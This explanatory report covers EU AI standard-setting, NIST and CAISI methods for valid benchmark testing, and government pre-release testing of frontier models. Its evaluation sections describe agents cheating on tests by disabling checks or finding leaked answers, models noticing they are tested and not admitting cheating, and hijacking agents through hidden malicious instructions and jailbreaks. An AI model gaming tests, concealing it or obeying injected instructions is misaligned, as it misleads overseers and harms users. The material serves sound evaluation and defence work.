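The main argument for tying law to standards is that companies need to know what the law requires. EVS, the Estonian standards body, argues this for EN 18286, saying that harmonised standards create legal certainty and give companies a clearer way to show that they comply. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) goes further and says that the standard "changes everything". Both organisations produce standards, so they have an interest in saying this, but the point about certainty is sound. The CV company could spend a great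 deal on lawyers without learning what "appropriate" robustness means, and a small company would find that expense hardest to bear.

Critics object that a private committee then provides the answer. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that AI standard-setting is "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, and release minutes and working documents. The Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025.

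The evidence about who controls the committee is poor. The European Commission has no official statistics on members' employers, and the list available to it shows only which national body appointed each expert. In its reply, it cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That counts against the claim that large companies dominate by numbers. But "independents" could include consultants who work for those companies, which is why the campaigners want clients disclosed. A headcount also doesn't measure influence, because large firms can pay for more of their experts' time.

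Organisations that speak for other interests do take part. Small Business Standards leads the working group on quality and risk management standards, and the trade union confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. The EU funds some of this participation. Its grants to four organisations representing small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers average about €4.2 million a year in total, for all standards and not just those on AI.

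The argument about democracy is stronger than the argument about numbers. Suppose the committee must decide how far a CV screener's accuracy may fall when a CV's layout changes. If employers use these systems to screen a million CVs in unfamiliar layouts each year, a limit of ten points instead of five could mean 50,000 more people wrongly sorted. Engineers can measure the fall, but deciding how much to tolerate means weighing applicants' chances against companies' costs, and elected politicians normally make that kind of decision.

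In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over crushed rock that had damaged a building, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, although a private body writes it, and that the Commission must closely monitor the drafting process. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked for free access to four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because citizens must be able to read the law that applies to them.

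The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that have become part of EU law, and holds that a standard does so when the Official Journal cites it. By that reasoning, the public has been entitled to see EN 18286 since October 2026. Earlier that year, the German standards body was selling the draft at prices from €149.80 (DIN, 2026). That is a small sum for a software company but a real obstacle for a rejected applicant who wants to know what rules the software had to follow.

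Public access to drafts, minutes and lists of participants is still in dispute. The Commission argues that these documents are not law and that disclosing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out in a letter of April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court had not ruled on such documents.

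The Commission also decided not to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude companies that make AI, whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason not to ban experts with an interest, but it does not justify concealing what the interest is. Publishing affiliations would let outsiders test the claim of corporate dominance without depriving the committee of expertise.

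The Commission's best answer is that a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. Governments and the European Parliament can also object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. It has shown some independence by criticising the drafts in 2025 and turning down ISO/IEC 42001. But the Commission accepts that it may not interfere with technical content as long as a standard fits the law, and the law requires only an "appropriate" level. Rejecting a standard will become harder as December 2027 approaches, because companies would be left without one. A credible plan for common specifications would strengthen the Commission's bargaining position, even if it never used them.

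On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission does not have to comply, but it has already proposed a new law on European standardisation. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), written for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, describes the proposal's new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, and its provisions on access to standards and the use of common specifications. As of October, Parliament and the member states had not yet agreed on it. EU laws of this kind usually take more than a year to pass, so JTC 21 will probably write most of the first AI standards under the current rules.

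## How governments make AI tests valid and comparable

A law or contract can require a certain level of performance only if somebody can measure it. Since late 2025 NIST and its testing centre CAISSI, then called CAISI, have published a series of documents on testing AI. The documents are meant to make results valid, so that a test measures what the tester wants to know, and comparable across models and testers. Several came out as drafts for comment.

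### Why a test score can mislead

Most tests of language models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark. Suppose the hospital wants to buy a model to answer nurses' questions about its drug guidelines, and finds a benchmark of 200 questions on the subject. Model A gets 80% and Model B gets 83%. The gap could have causes other than Model B being better at the task.

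Model B may have been trained on some of the questions. If 30 of them were on a web page in its training data, and it answers all 30 correctly, it needs only 80% on the other 170 to score 83% overall.

The scoring may also be wrong. Another language model often marks the answers, and it may reject a correct one because it is worded unusually. The answer key can also contain mistakes. If it is wrong for 10 of the 200 questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 95%.

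Testers may run the same test with different instructions, numbers of attempts or tools. While checking its own work, CAISI discovered that it had been giving models internet access on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of repairing real software, while other evaluators had not. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI learned this from transcripts the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow internet access.

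Chance matters as well. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a second run might put Model A ahead.

### Agents that exploit the test

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes two ways an AI agent can use its tools to score well on a test without solving the task as intended. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough of a security puzzle. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task, for instance by disabling the checks that its code has to pass. CAISI counts both as cheating, even if the agent broke no stated rule, because the resulting score is misleading.

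CAISI built a tool to search the records of its past tests for cheating. Agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the records for Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and the total for SWE-bench Verified was about the same. The rate was at least 4.8% on an internal benchmark that requires agents to exploit a particular weakness in a server, because some agents crashed the server instead. A rate of 0.3% would rarely change a ranking, but 4.8% is more than the gap between Model A and Model B, and cheating would favour whichever model did it more.

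Other evaluators have found larger effects. NIST's *Background* describes a test by the company Scale AI in which models' performance fell by about 15% after the testers blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic made "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, which no model could pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. These rates can't be applied to ordinary tests, where a model can also succeed honestly, but the link with capability suggests that the problem will grow. According to CyberScoop, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

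CAISI's main remedy is to review the transcripts. People cannot read them all, so CAISI has several AI models review each one and uses human checks to refine the models' instructions. It started with AI reviewers that flagged too much, to reduce the risk of missing something, and found that they became more accurate when given the intended solution.

Testers can also close loopholes, but stricter limits can make a model look less capable than it is. CAISI now runs coding tests offline. In cybersecurity tests, it lets agents install software and visit approved websites, because its records showed agents using the internet for legitimate purposes, such as reading documentation. It also rewrote unclear rules. One had barred agents from looking up "any additional information" about a weakness, although human researchers routinely download the affected program's source code to study it. The new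 rule allows such downloads but still bans looking up ready-made attacks.

### The three steps in AI 800-2

CAISI set out a general procedure in a draft called AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. It took comments from 30 January to 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the procedure into three steps, which the hospital could apply as follows:

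1. Define the aim and select a benchmark. The hospital wants to know how often a model will give its nurses the correct dose. A well-known medical exam would be easy to obtain, but it would mostly test other knowledge.
2. Implement and run the test. The hospital decides on the instructions, the documents the model may search, the number of runs and the method of marking. It tries these out on a few questions, fixes any faults, and then runs the full test in the same way for each model.
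3. Analyse and report the results. The hospital gives each score with its margin of error, describes the settings, and states what the test did not cover, such as questions in other languages.

The second step usually involves experiments to find instructions and tools that bring out a model's full ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies, includes such experiments in its practices for automated tests. However, they can bias a comparison. If the hospital spends a week improving the instructions for Model A and an hour on those for Model B, the scores will partly reflect that difference in effort.

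NIST recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they don't suit every purpose. It also asked commenters which of the practices in its draft were established and which were still emerging, so the draft is better read as a first attempt at a common method than as a settled one.

### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

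In NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory introduced a distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the specific questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included. If a model scores 80% on a 200-question benchmark, 80% may be the best estimate of both, but the margins of error differ.

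To see why, suppose the hospital asks Model A each of the 200 questions five times, and 800 of the 1,000 answers are correct. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of the answers is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose also that 60% of this variance, or 0.096, lies between questions, because some are consistently harder than others. The remaining 0.064 lies within questions, because the model sometimes gets the same question right and sometimes wrong.

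For the fixed set, only the second part creates uncertainty. The hospital has asked every question in the set, so luck enters only through the model's varying answers, of which there are 1,000:

standard error = √(0.064 / 1,000) = 0.008

95% margin = 1.96 × 0.008 = 0.016, or 1.6 points

For the wider population, luck also affects which 200 questions ended up in the benchmark:

standard error = √(0.096 / 200 + 0.064 / 1,000) = 0.0233

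95% margin = 1.96 × 0.0233 = 0.046, or 4.6 points

The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that Model A's accuracy is between 78.4% and 81.6% on this benchmark, and between 75.4% and 84.6% on questions of this kind in general.

Suppose Model B scores 83% on the same test, with about the same margins. The margin for the difference between two independent scores is √2 times the margin for one. On the fixed set, that is 2.2 points, so Model B's 3-point lead is probably real. For the population, it would be 6.5 points if each model had answered a separate sample of questions. But both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so some of the sampling error cancels out. If the models' success rates on individual questions have a correlation of 0.7, the margin for the difference is about 4 points. This is still larger than Model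 B's lead, so the hospital could not tell which model would do better on new questions. NIST found the same pattern in real data on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, where some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Running each question 50 times instead of five would cut the margin for the fixed set to 0.5 points, but the margin for the population would only fall to 4.3. Asking 1,000 different questions once each would cut the population margin to 2.5 points and take no more answers than the original test. Testers therefore have a practical reason to spend money on writing questions before spending it on computing.

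All these margins assume that the benchmark is a fair sample of the questions that matter. If the questions came from an American textbook and the hospital is in Leeds, the true error could be much larger, and no formula applied to the scores would reveal it.

AI 800-3 also recommends a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing, the generalized linear mixed model. Instead of only averaging the scores, the tester estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. In a simple version,

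log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d,

where p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 1, and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 3. The method treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider distribution, which is how it gives an estimate for questions that nobody has asked.

When its assumptions fit the data, this method gives similar scores to simple averaging, but often with narrower margins of error. NIST tried it on results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty ratings had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Estimates of question difficulty can also help testers find faulty questions. However, the method needs more assumptions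 than averaging does. Testers can check some of them against the data, and NIST wants testers to disclose their assumptions.

Dividing the variance is useful in its own right. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks in the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one on reading simple tables and the other on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their answers to the same question varied more on the arguments than on the tables, where they more often got a question consistently right or consistently wrong. These are different risks for a buyer. The hospital could warn nurses about a type of question that its model always gets wrong, but not about errors that come and go. The average does not distinguish these risks, which may be why Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) includes its researchers' findings on the reliability of agents.

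### Tailored assessments and withheld data

A shared benchmark makes models easy to compare, but it may not fit a particular organisation's needs. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft, AI 200-2, that helps an organisation build its own assessment. NIST accepted comments from 7 August to 6 October 2026. The organisation tests the system through what NIST calls "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks", each related to something the organisation wants to measure. For a hospital, an event might be a simulated night shift in which nurses use the model. The tools might include a log of the model's answers and a questionnaire, and the blocks might be accuracy, speed and how often nurses notice a wrong dose.

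*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". The organisation decides what it needs to know before it chooses any measurements, and ends by asking what the results justify. Marks, a risk consultant, notes that the draft has no standard list of tests to pass, and warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being useful once people make it a target. He fears that companies will turn the framework into a checklist.

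His concern is reasonable, but the flexibility also has drawbacks. Two hospitals that build their own assessments cannot easily compare results. A vendor that designs its own assessment can leave out the conditions in which its product fails, so a buyer would need to see the assessment's design as well as the score.

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) platform in July 2026. An organisation submits unpublished data and a task, and developers submit models. NIST withholds the data from the developers, runs every model on it and scores them all the same way. It plans to publish each model's results by name, with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). Data owners learn how leading models do on their own problem without running a test themselves.

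The platform started with only three tests and results from one model, though NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which scheduled testing to begin in August, the first three all involve analysing images, for quantum science, genomics and public safety. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away. Because the test questions are secret, outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. Withholding the data also does not make it representative. NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, though some generalisation may be possible once the platform has many more of them.

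### Measuring how much AI helps people

A model's test score may be a poor measure of what people achieve with it. Nurses might ask the drug model unclear questions or ignore its correct answers. The same gap matters for security, because a model with extensive chemistry knowledge is more dangerous if it lets novices do something they could not do with a search engine. SP 2400-801, a draft that NIST published in November 2026, covers measuring uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do.

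The standard design for such a study is a randomised controlled trial. For example, the hospital might randomly divide 100 nurses into two groups of 50 and give each nurse one difficult dosing problem. One group can use the model and the usual reference works, while the other can use only the reference works. If 40 nurses with the model and 30 without it get the right answer, the uplift is 80% − 60% = 20 percentage points. Because the groups differ only by chance and by access to the model, the hospital can attribute the difference in results to the model within a margin of error.

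That margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 17.5 points, so the true uplift could be anything from about 2 to 38 points. Halving the margin would take 400 nurses. Testers can get 1,000 benchmark answers from a model in minutes, but a trial needs people, supervision and usually payment, and the developer may have replaced the model before the trial ends.

A crossover design needs fewer people because each nurse solves one problem with the model and another without it, in random order, so differences in skill between nurses largely cancel out. However, nurses who use the model in the first round may learn something from it that helps them in the second. In either design, the result also depends on what the control group may use. If the control group may use last year's model, the trial measures what the new model adds to the old one, which will usually be less than what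 it adds to books. Two studies of the same model can therefore report very different uplift without either being wrong, so readers need to know what the control group had.

To test an AI system for dangerous skills, researchers have to use harmless substitutes for the real task. They then have to argue that success at the substitute indicates success at the real task.

### Monitoring after release

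All these tests take place under conditions that the tester controls. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, examined what happens afterwards. Their report, NIST's AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted monitoring into six categories, which apply to the hospital's scan model as well as to chatbots:

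| Category | What to monitor | Possible problem with the scan model |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | It finds fewer tumours after the hospital changes its scanner |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Results take an hour when the servers are busy |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Radiologists stop checking scans that the model marks as clear |
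| Security | Attacks and misuse | Someone submits altered scans |
| Compliance | Whether the system meets laws and standards | The hospital has not kept the required records |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Trainees see fewer difficult scans and learn less |

Human factors made up a larger share of workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. The hospital's case shows why practitioners might care about it, since a model that finds 94 of every 100 tumours could leave patients worse off if radiologists found 96 before they began relying on it.

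The report lists problems rather than giving instructions. Participants complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring, and one said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Much of the difficulty lies in getting information. A developer does not know how people use its model unless the organisations that deploy it share this information, which privacy law or a contract may prevent. Employees may also use AI through personal accounts that their employer cannot see. Human reviewers struggle to keep up as the number of users grows, and companies under competitive pressure have little reason to publish their failures.

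These are the views of people who chose to attend or publish, so they show what experts find difficult but not how often monitoring fails. The gaps remained in November 2026, when NIST's report on incident management listed monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents among the areas for future work.

### Whether laboratory results predict behaviour in use

Better statistics and withheld questions make a score a more reliable measure of performance on the test, but they do not establish that a higher-scoring system will cause fewer problems in practice. Rao and colleagues cite evidence that even rigorously tested models do not always perform in the real world as their tests suggested. They also report that some models have detected that they were being tested, so these models may behave differently in use. If so, the resulting error would be worse than random error,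 because running more tests of the same kind would not reduce it.

NIST's ARIA programme tries to narrow the gap between tests and real use by testing in three layers. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, testers first check whether a system performs as advertised, then probe it for malicious uses, and finally watch people use it in realistic scenarios. In its report on the pilot, NIST said it was still working on how to assess robustness across a wider range of contexts and how to carry uncertainty through to the final results. Even in realistic scenarios, people who know they are in a study may check the answers more carefully than they would when tired at work.

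The hospital could check its own benchmark after buying Model A. Each month it might pick 200 real questions at random and have a pharmacist mark the model's answers. Suppose only 70% were right, compared with 80% on the benchmark. The 10-point gap would exceed the margin of error for the difference, about 8 points, so the hospital would know that the benchmark had not represented its nurses' questions.

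To learn whether benchmarks generally predict performance in use, researchers would have to study many models in many workplaces and see whether those with higher benchmark scores did better. NIST does not appear to have published such a comparison. It would be expensive, since experts would have to mark real work that has no answer key. Companies would also have to share records of their failures, and models would have to stay in service long enough for researchers to collect the data.

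## How government institutes test the most capable models

Government testers face the same measurement problems as other testers. They can also test a model before its release only if the developer lets them, since neither CAISSI nor Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) can demand access. The leading developers have mostly cooperated, and the tests have produced some of the best public evidence on how well AI models resist attack. But most results stay private, and in autumn 2026 a White House request interrupted UK AISI's access for more than two weeks.

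### From agreement to report

Testing starts with an agreement between an institute and a developer. The US institute signed its first two in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. They provided for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers named in NIST's announcements to five. MeriTalk reported that it had also renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. The home page of the UK AI Security Institute mentions one such agreement, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also shared unreleased models with the UK institute.

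The developer then provides access, and the testers may need more than one version of the model. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and add separate software that blocks dangerous questions or answers. Testers want as few of these safeguards as possible when measuring what a model can do, because they could otherwise mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. They also need the version that the public will get, so that they can test how well its safeguards work. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

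Specialists from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers can use secret questions and answers.

After testing a model, the institute tells the developer what it found. Under the 2024 agreements, the US institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The developer decides what to change, and neither institute can delay a release.

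The public sees little of this testing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The assessments of named models that it published in 2025 and 2026 mainly covered Chinese ones, so outsiders know more about its findings on DeepSeek's models than on those from the five companies that signed agreements.

### How easily attackers can hijack an agent

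In January 2025 the US institute showed how much a security result can depend on the effort behind the attack. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, the testers give the agent an ordinary task and hide a malicious instruction in data it encounters along the way. The hijacking succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks.

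The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from the American and British institutes then designed new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, to check that they worked beyond the tasks used to build them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so a buyer who had seen only the earlier result would have badly underestimated the risk. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had not designed them for those.

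CAISI also measured how repeated attempts affect an attacker's success rate. It used five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. On average, a single attempt at each task succeeded 57% of the time, and the rate rose to 80% after 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so the agent must have resisted some attacks fairly consistently. The 80% figure is still the relevant one for the hospital's booking agent, because an attacker can send it 25 emails for free.

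Averaging also gives all five tasks equal weight, however serious they are. Stealing the files succeeded less often than most of the others, but one theft could do more harm than any number of harmless emails. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately.

Agents running on newer models than the one in the 2025 figures can still be hijacked. The security company Gray Swan held a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which summarises a joint analysis with Gray Swan, UK AISI and several developers.

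That is about 19,000 attempts per model, so even a model with quite a strong defence could have failed once. The differences between models are more informative. Some fell to far more attacks than others, and the more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. A tester with limited time might therefore do best to develop attacks on the most robust model available and reuse them on others.

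### CAISI's assessments of Chinese models

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI can therefore test these models without an agreement with the developers, who cannot limit what it publishes.

In September 2025 CAISI compared several DeepSeek models with American ones. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions. Testers tricked some DeepSeek agents into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

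CAISI evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, and in July it published CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which gives scores for both Chinese models alongside American ones. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproduced two of the results that Z.ai had reported, to rule out a faulty installation. It tested the American models' capabilities with their outer safeguards switched off. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

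| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning a known software flaw into a working attack | 21.4 | Not given | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: difficult security puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (partly estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
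| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond: difficult science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The gap between the Chinese and American models depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by less than two points on the science questions, by 14 on SWE-bench Verified and by 38 on PortBench. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, so no developer could have trained a model on its tasks, whereas SWE-bench Verified has been public for years. Leaked answers may explain part of the difference between the gaps on these two tests, though the tests also involve different work. Nearly all of these models do so well on the science questions that there is little room for a gap.

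Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. This is a good argument for government testing, since a buyer who relied on Z.ai's account would have expected a better model.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older than GLM-5.2. UK AISI separately compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like the leading closed models of four to seven months before. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The two institutes' estimates agree well. They suggest that if testers find a dangerous hacking skill in a new closed model, they may have only about half a year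 before anyone can download a model that also has it.

CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It then used software that automatically searches for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so CAISI says GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than the other open-weight models.

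Whether GLM-5.2 refused hacking requests depended on whether they looked malicious. It refused most of 30 openly malicious questions, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten practical attack-development tasks that CAISI gave it without stating a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

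Even if an open-weight model refused every harmful request in testing, people could still misuse it, because someone who runs the model on their own computer can remove the safeguards. CAISI therefore treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

### Safeguards and dual-use chemistry

UK AISI has tested how long experts take to get past models' safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, it reported finding universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on a wide range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested. But they had become harder to find. For biological misuse, its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Seven hours would discourage a casual user but not a determined group, and the comparison covers only two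 models.

Jailbreaks matter less if a model answers dangerous questions without one. DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale AI released in October 2026, covers chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale developed it under a February 2025 research agreement with CAISSI, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts selected 600 questions on topics such as designing and synthesising molecules, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

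Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were generally right about 50% of the time, and the best reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models and the experts often assessed the seriousness of a question's harmful uses differently. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use, it usually answered the question. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

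Most people who ask about a synthesis are probably students or chemists, and a model that refused them all would be little use to them, so answering can be reasonable. But the models did not seem to weigh risk against benefit at all, which is worrying. The accuracy scores are harder to interpret, because Scale wanted to know how much a novice gains from using a model, and a benchmark alone cannot measure that.

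### Executive Order 14409

The order of June 2026 on early access to new models, Executive Order 14409, set up a separate scheme that deals only with hacking ability. It has four steps:

1. A small group of national security officials builds classified benchmarks that measure advanced cyber capabilities, and sets a threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides which models meet it. These become "covered frontier models", a term that the order does not define publicly.
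3. The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which gives them time to strengthen their defences before other people can use it.

Developers used to choose their early-access partners themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak. In July, two unnamed sources told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate who got access, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that the administration did not approve companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, because a government can influence who gets a model first without formally approving its release.

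The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that officials had met the order's deadline and begun talks on the next steps, and that the voluntary tests take place before a model's wider release and measure its ability to attack computer systems. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework.

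The main objection to the scheme is that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside expert able to catch errors. Suppose the benchmark had 100 hacking tasks and a threshold of 60, but faults made 10 tasks impossible. A model that solved 58 would fall short, although it had solved 64% of the 90 working tasks, and the government would not ask for early access to it. Faults like this are common in published benchmarks, and outsiders usually find them.

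There are good reasons for some secrecy. Developers could train their models on a published test, and its tasks might reveal software weaknesses or show foreign governments which skills worry the United States. A long argument about the benchmark could also use up the 30 days.

The federation's proposal meets most of these concerns. The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but checking the benchmark before anyone uses it would not delay the test of a particular model. One weakness is that the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the centres would be more independent of the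 developers than of the agency whose work they were checking.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. These criteria have less need for secrecy than the hacking tests, since a company that runs a power grid could learn how to qualify without learning anything about the tests. Publishing them would also make it harder to reward political allies with early access.

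### What voluntary tests can establish

Testing can prove that a model has a skill or a weakness, but it is much weaker evidence that the model lacks one. The agent that resisted 89% of hijacking attempts in January 2025 resisted only 19% after specialists had worked on attacking it, and a more skilled team might have lowered that figure further. When an institute reports that it found no serious problem, readers need to know how many people looked, for how long, and with what access.

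Access is also voluntary, so developers choose which models to submit and when. Without a list of the models that developers withheld, outsiders cannot work out what share CAISI's forty evaluations covered. Developers can also change a model or its safeguards after the test. Outsiders can repeat some of the work on GLM-5.2 because its weights are public, but they cannot check a confidential result on an unreleased model.

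One advantage of cooperation is that it has given testers versions of models without safeguards, which a company under legal compulsion might hand over only if the law specifically mentioned them. Cooperation also seems to produce useful findings. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. The value of those findings depends on how many of the vulnerabilities developers fixed, and on whether they would have found them anyway.

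The American approach may be becoming less voluntary. On 9 October President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). This requires much less of developers than submitting a model before release, but Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements.

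### Whether UK AISI needs legal powers

In late September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. The administration dropped its request in October, and the institute regained access after 17 days.

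The episode sharpened a debate about whether the institute can rely on goodwill for access to models. Calls for regulation were growing by 23 October, when Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving it the power to compel access would take new legislation. The case for such a law is that the institute's most distinctive work depends on seeing models early, and a foreign government was able to stop that with a request. The EU's AI Office already has legal powers of this kind.

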